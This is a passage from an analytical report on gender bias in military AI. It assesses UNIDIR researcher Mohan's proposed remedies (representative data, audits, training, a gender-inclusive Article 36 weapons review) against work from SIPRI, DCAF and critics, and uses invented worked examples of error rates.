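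As evidence of biased software, Pytlak and colleagues cite the 2021 article by Smith and Rustagi that reports the review of 133 AI systems. The compendium and the 2024 factsheet share this source, so their findings are not independent.

The compendium also reports that only half the indicators in national databases, on subjects such as health and education, have separate figures for women and men, and that 32 per cent have no data from the past decade. Women also make up only about a quarter of the cybersecurity workforce. Pytlak and colleagues think this can lead teams to overlook dangers to women when they assess threats or assemble datasets. This is plausible, but as hard to prove as Mohan's account of a "gender vacuum".

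Participants insisted that the subject does not concern only women. Some men and boys, for instance, face pressure to monitor or control their partners online.

Pytlak and colleagues collected practices that people in the field recommend but did not test whether any reduce harm. They acknowledge that the field lacks good measures. In an earlier study of international cybersecurity forums, Pytlak found that all of them had brought gender into their work, but that in some cases no tools existed to assess the results.

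### Traces of influence

The clearest signs of influence are at the GGE. The six states that Bode lists as sponsors of the 2024 working paper also hosted the March event with UNIDIR. But they submitted the paper for the same session, so they were evidently already interested, and the event does not show that Mohan's research persuaded them.

A second event, in August 2024, reached a somewhat wider group. Seven states hosted it, this time including Austria and Luxembourg, and Mohan moderated. The invitation, UNIDIR's *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists a brigadier general from Singapore's defence ministry among the speakers, though Singapore was not a host. Having a serving officer on the panel matters because armed forces hold the test data that this research lacks.

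By 2026 the subject was less visible. The UN's disarmament office lists the side events at both of that year's sessions, and none of the titles or descriptions mention bias or gender (UNODA, 2026). UNIDIR's events were about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

The rolling text's clause on bias is consistent with what Mohan had asked for, but it can't be traced to her. Delegates had been discussing bias in datasets since 2019, before she first worked at UNIDIR. The December 2025 draft did not include her more distinctive request, that states consider gender explicitly.

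## What Mohan recommends to states, and how well it is supported

In her March 2024 slides for diplomats, Mohan divides the remedies for bias into two groups. Substantive measures change the AI systems and the rules around them, through data, algorithms, training and policy. Participatory measures bring more women into software, the armed forces, diplomacy and research. A state could adopt either group without the other.

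### Better data

Mohan expects states would have to build or improve representative datasets from the ground up. She takes her methods from Data2X, a civil society organisation under the United Nations Foundation. They include giving national statistics offices more money, using more data from phones and online activity, and separating figures for women and men in existing international databases.

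These methods suit official statistics better than weapons. A statistics office can count the women in a district, which would help a planner estimate who might be near a target. But it has no drone images of women, which a detector would need for training. Phone data can also undercount women. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 legal study, gives the example of a system that treats phone activity as a sign of civilians and so overlooks people with little access to phones. In many places, more of those people would be women than men.

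Balanced data also go out of date when conflict changes a population and its behaviour. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in a conflict, and that civilians change how they move around. A military dataset therefore has to match the people where and when the system is used, and equal numbers of women and men would not guarantee that.

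### Audits, explanations and threat modelling

Once the data are in order, Mohan wants developers to audit the model for bias it has learned or exaggerated. She recommends explainable AI, a set of tools meant to show why a model produced an output. For an image, such a tool might highlight the areas that most affected the output. If a classifier flagged a man as a fighter and the tool highlighted his headscarf, the developers would know that the model was relying on dress.

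Mohan names toolkits from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Microsoft's, called Fairlearn, compares a model's performance between groups and helps developers reduce the differences, which is a different job from the one she describes. Explaining a model is harder. Persi Paoli and colleagues, including Mohan, call it an unresolved technical problem, and SIPRI reports that some experts think nobody can adequately audit or interpret military systems based on machine learning. Testers can still count a model's errors for women and men without knowing how it works inside, though an opaque model makes it hard to find the cause of any gap.

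Buyers may also lack access to the data. Some government representatives told SIPRI's researchers that they would never buy a system if the developer withheld its training data. The researchers could not tell how many states take that position.

Mohan puts gendered threat modelling last, to catch whatever the earlier checks missed, but she does not set out its steps. It might identify dangers like one Chandler raises, that data an army collects on women and children during a relief mission could later help someone attack them. An accuracy test would not reveal this danger, because the system could be working correctly.

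### Training and policy

In the UNIDIR factsheet, Mohan and Cho recommend that everyone who designs, develops or deploys autonomous weapons receive gender training as part of their technical training. This training might help annotators notice stereotyped labels, but Mohan cites no study showing that it reduces a model's errors.

Persi Paoli and colleagues describe more specific training, in which military personnel learn how developers tested a system, which benchmarks they used and what results it got. If operators knew that a detector missed women far more often than men, they could look again before relying on it. SIPRI leaves open whether the duty to spot bias would overburden people who have to decide quickly.

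Mohan asks governments to include AI in their national action plans on women, peace and security, which few have done. The effect would depend on the wording. A promise to address bias would not commit a government to any specific action unless the plan also included a requirement, such as having the defence ministry report test results separately for women and men by a set date. In her 2025 factsheet, Mohan also recommends that specialists in women, peace and security join discussions of AI, and that AI specialists join theirs.

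### Participation and the fellowship

To broaden participation, Mohan recommends that technology employers hire, keep and promote a more diverse workforce, and that armed forces stop treating soldiering as naturally male. Mohan also recommends that governments send more women to negotiate on AI, and that universities and institutes encourage more women to publish research on it.

UNIDIR itself runs the Women in AI Fellowship, a course for early- and mid-career women diplomats. It scheduled the 2024 course for five days in Geneva in late May. The programme covered AI technology and governance, the uses and dangers of AI in security, and the links between gender and military AI. Governments could nominate candidates, or diplomats could apply directly.

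The fellowship could help a delegate argue over a clause on bias, but it does not train engineers or weapons reviewers. Limiting it to women also conflicts slightly with Mohan's 2023 brief, where she advises against involving only women and minority genders in gender-specific work on technology and security. However, the course is mostly about AI, and it is meant to correct a gender imbalance among negotiators.

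More diverse teams will not necessarily produce fairer systems. SIPRI warns that diversity efforts can become performative if institutional barriers still prevent the new members from changing anything.

### The gender review

Mohan's most distinctive proposal is a gender review of new weapons. It has three parts:

1. The state carries out its usual Article 36 review.
2. The reviewers split the resulting data by gender and look for effects that fall mainly on one group.
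3. People trained in gender and military affairs, such as gender advisers, take part in the review.

Mohan credits the idea of including a gender analysis in weapons reviews to Andrea Farrés Jiménez, who set it out in *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* (Just Security, August 2022). The idea dates back to at least 2015, when Cecilia Tengroth, a legal adviser at the Swedish Red Cross, argued for it in the organization's *IHL and Gender*.

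Farrés Jiménez asked for more than Mohan's summary suggests. In the Just Security article, reviewers consider gender while a state is still studying and developing a weapon. They ask how differences in status, movement and access to services expose women and men to different harm, and their findings go into the rules for using the weapon. In Mohan's version, reviewers split the data by gender after finishing their ordinary work. That may be too late, because they can't split the data if the testers never recorded whether each person was a woman or a man.

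Tengroth considers the objection that gender is irrelevant to a weapons review because most modern weapons would kill both a barefoot woman of 45 kilograms and a man of 125 kilograms in body armour. She replies that weapons affect women and men differently because they have different roles in a conflict, and that the indirect and long-term effects differ too. AI adds another reason to consider gender, since the software that helps choose the target may make more mistakes about one sex.

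In 2023 Mohan wrote that only a few countries were known to review weapons, and that none had yet made gender a particular consideration. Sweden's records are consistent with the second claim. The Swedish government set up a permanent review body with legal, military, medical and technical experts in 1974. The Swedish Red Cross asked to see its records for 2003 to 2013, when the body assessed two or three projects a year. In the unclassified papers, gender came up once, when an American manufacturer noted that a non-lethal radiation weapon had a particular effect on overweight men. The body's written decisions are brief, so its members may have discussed gender without recording it.

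Bias checks in legal reviews were still not routine by March 2026. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) reports on an expert roundtable in Geneva, where participants listed such checks among the steps states should take.

A state that adopted the review would still have to decide what to do if it found a difference in error rates. No treaty sets how large a difference makes a weapon unlawful. Humanitarian law forbids "adverse distinction", meaning unfavourable treatment on grounds such as sex or race, but SIPRI notes that it is unclear whether this covers targeting as well as the treatment of people a force already holds. The duty to take precautions in attack is a stronger legal basis for addressing bias, because a force could breach it by ignoring a bias it should have foreseen, even if it meant no harm. In a shorter version of the SIPRI study,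 Bruun and Bo conclude that reducing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. Such an obligation would give a defence ministry with little interest in gender equality a reason to run the tests.

### A worked audit

In an invented example, testers show a detector 900 men and 100 women. It misses 18 of the men (2 per cent) and 12 of the women (12 per cent), so its overall miss rate is 3 per cent. A report that gave only the overall rate would not show that the detector misses women at six times the rate it misses men.

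The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of men and women tested. With 500 men and 500 women, and the same two error rates, the detector would miss 70 people, or 7 per cent. A sample of 100 women also gives only a rough estimate, since 12 misses are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of about 7 to 20 per cent. Separate figures for older women, or for women in wheelchairs, would require a much larger test.

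Suppose a second program decides who is a fighter, and the testers try it on 500 civilian men and 500 civilian women. It wrongly flags 8 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women as fighters. There are two ways to make the rates equal.

| Invented case | Civilian men flagged | Civilian women flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Women's rate raised to 8% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
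| Men's rate lowered to 1% | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both changes remove the gap, but the first puts 35 more civilians in danger. Equal error rates do not ensure safety, so a reviewer should compare the groups' error rates and also set a maximum rate for each group.

If the developer lowers the men's rate by requiring stronger evidence before the program flags a man, the program will probably miss more real fighters, and commanders may object. The exercise also depends on knowing which people in the test really were civilians, and records of past targeting would not establish that.

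### The 2025 road map

In the UNIDIR road map, Persi Paoli and colleagues treat bias as both a technical and an ethical problem. They give the example of an intelligence system that mistakes people for threats because it has learned nothing about cultures in which civilians carry weapons. They write that such biases "have proven difficult to correct and mitigate". Mohan was more optimistic in her 2023 brief, writing that most of the gaps had potential solutions.

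Two of the road map's ten recommendations are close to hers. One is that defence organisations invest in representative, disaggregated data and adopt guidelines on data sources and minimising bias. The other is to repeat legal reviews, once during development and again before deployment. Persi Paoli and colleagues also write in the road map that an AI system's performance may change as it takes in new data, and that a system that passes its tests in a desert may not work as well in snow, which is a particular problem when allies share software. An error rate from one review could therefore be wrong after the system is updated or sold.

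None of the ten recommendations mentions gender, and the road map does not propose a gender review. However, it goes further than Mohan's own texts by advising governments to state in their national strategies which uses of AI they will avoid, as well as which they will pursue.

### Evidence that the remedies work

The recommendation to test by group has the strongest evidence behind it, as a way of finding bias. *Gender Shades* and NIST's evaluations both revealed gaps that an overall error rate would have hidden. Chandler describes developers who published results by group for a program that detects smiles. The results showed that it was especially likely to label older men as smiling when they were not, and the developers suggested training it further on pictures of older men.

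Finding a gap does not ensure that anyone closes it, as the uneven progress of face recognition shows. It is also uncertain whether more balanced data would help.

There is a little evidence on gender advisers, though none of it concerns AI. In a chapter of the Swedish Red Cross book, Sally Longworth and Ola Engdahl of the Swedish Defence University studied advisers who served with Swedish forces in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013. They read the advisers' final reports and sent the advisers questionnaires. The advisers had some influence on planning and on how the force gathered information. One advised that Afghan policewomen take part in searches. But the advisers had little or no influence on dynamic targeting, in which a force decides during an operation whether to attack, and not much on the choice of weapons.

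The study was small and relied on the advisers' own accounts, but it suggests that adding an expert does little if decision-makers don't ask for advice. An Article 36 review may be a better setting because it takes place before the fighting and allows more time.

Mohan cites no study that measures whether threat modelling, action plans or the fellowship reduce errors in military software. She knew of no state that had adopted the gender review, so there are no results to assess. The DCAF report says more bluntly of mitigation in general that no one had yet presented evidence that the measures needed to comply with humanitarian law are possible. This doesn't prove them impossible, but a state that wants to field such a system should have to supply the evidence.

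### Limits on use

SIPRI's researchers assume that no one can remove bias entirely, so they look for ways to limit the harm as well as improve the software. They interviewed five experts and held a workshop with 15 in February 2025, using hypothetical cases. Most of the experts would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature. These limits would rule out attacks on people, or on a house that fighters were using as a command post.

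Their reason is that bias does most damage when software has to interpret human behaviour. In one of the workshop's cases, a drone that waits over an area for a target would hold fire if it detected someone raising their arms, but it could still kill a person who surrendered in another way. Balancing the numbers of women and men in the training data would not correct that mistake, but a rule against attacking people would prevent it.

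Mohan's tests would still be needed with the limits in place, because the limits apply to autonomous weapons, while many AI tools only recommend targets to a person. For those tools, SIPRI relies on users to check the output against other sources, which they can do better if they know which groups the tool tends to miss.

### Gender analysis as an aid to lawful attack

The 36 participants at the DCAF roundtable, who included Mohan, military lawyers and diplomats, discussed gender analysis as a practical way to help commanders obey the law. A commander has to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. A planner who knows that women in a village fetch water at dawn, for example, can make a better estimate and perhaps change the time of the attack. They also heard that Ukraine's DELTA system records civilian movements separately for adults and children, which helps aid workers meet children's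 needs.

This gives armed forces a reason of their own to collect the data Mohan wants. But some participants feared that applying the women, peace and security agenda to autonomous weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate, when many of the agenda's supporters want to ban them. According to the report, the agenda still draws attention to gendered harm and strengthens accountability. The fear would be harder to dismiss if every gender review ended in approval, so a review that could lead a state to reject a weapon would address it better than one that only recommends corrections.

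### The case for keeping AI out

In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Ray Acheson argues that states should keep AI out of military systems altogether. Acheson directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will and spoke at a United Nations event that SIPRI and Germany hosted. One of Acheson's reasons is that bias may be deliberate, because a force could program a weapon to attack people with certain characteristics. Acheson adds that the largest AI companies are resisting attempts to reduce bias.

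The main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Acheson cites an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, which reported that the only human check was whether the target was male, and that one source said this took about 20 seconds. Mohan's remedies would not have corrected this. Better data and gender training help people who want to avoid a mistake, but by the magazine's account, the users had made sex part of their procedure. An outside audit might have exposed the practice, but the state whose conduct is in question carries out the Article 36 review itself.

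Acheson's conclusion is much broader than this example, because it would also rule out software that plans evacuations or delivers medical supplies. Acheson says such benefits are asserted without evidence. Removing AI also would not end the presumption that men are fighters. The argument is strongest for systems that select people to attack, where AI can apply that presumption to far more people and much faster.

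### Better data about potential targets

Chandler worries that people better represented in targeting data "are also targets who can be killed", a concern that applies directly to Mohan's advice about data. Chandler warns that even ordinary photographs on the internet could become the basis for lethal weapons, and that for many people, being included in such data will mean being watched and controlled. SIPRI's researchers, writing from a legal perspective, similarly argue that the more closely a dataset matches a local population, the more information an army has to collect about those people, which reduces their privacy.

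Mohan could reply that a system that fails to detect civilians also endangers them, and that leaving women out of the data would not keep them safe. This is a good argument for collecting data to detect civilians and spare them, but a weaker one for collecting data that identify individuals, because a detector can learn to recognise women from a distance without identifying any of them. The same pictures could still serve both purposes, so states that follow her advice on data would also need rules on who may hold the pictures, what they may use them for and when they must destroy them.
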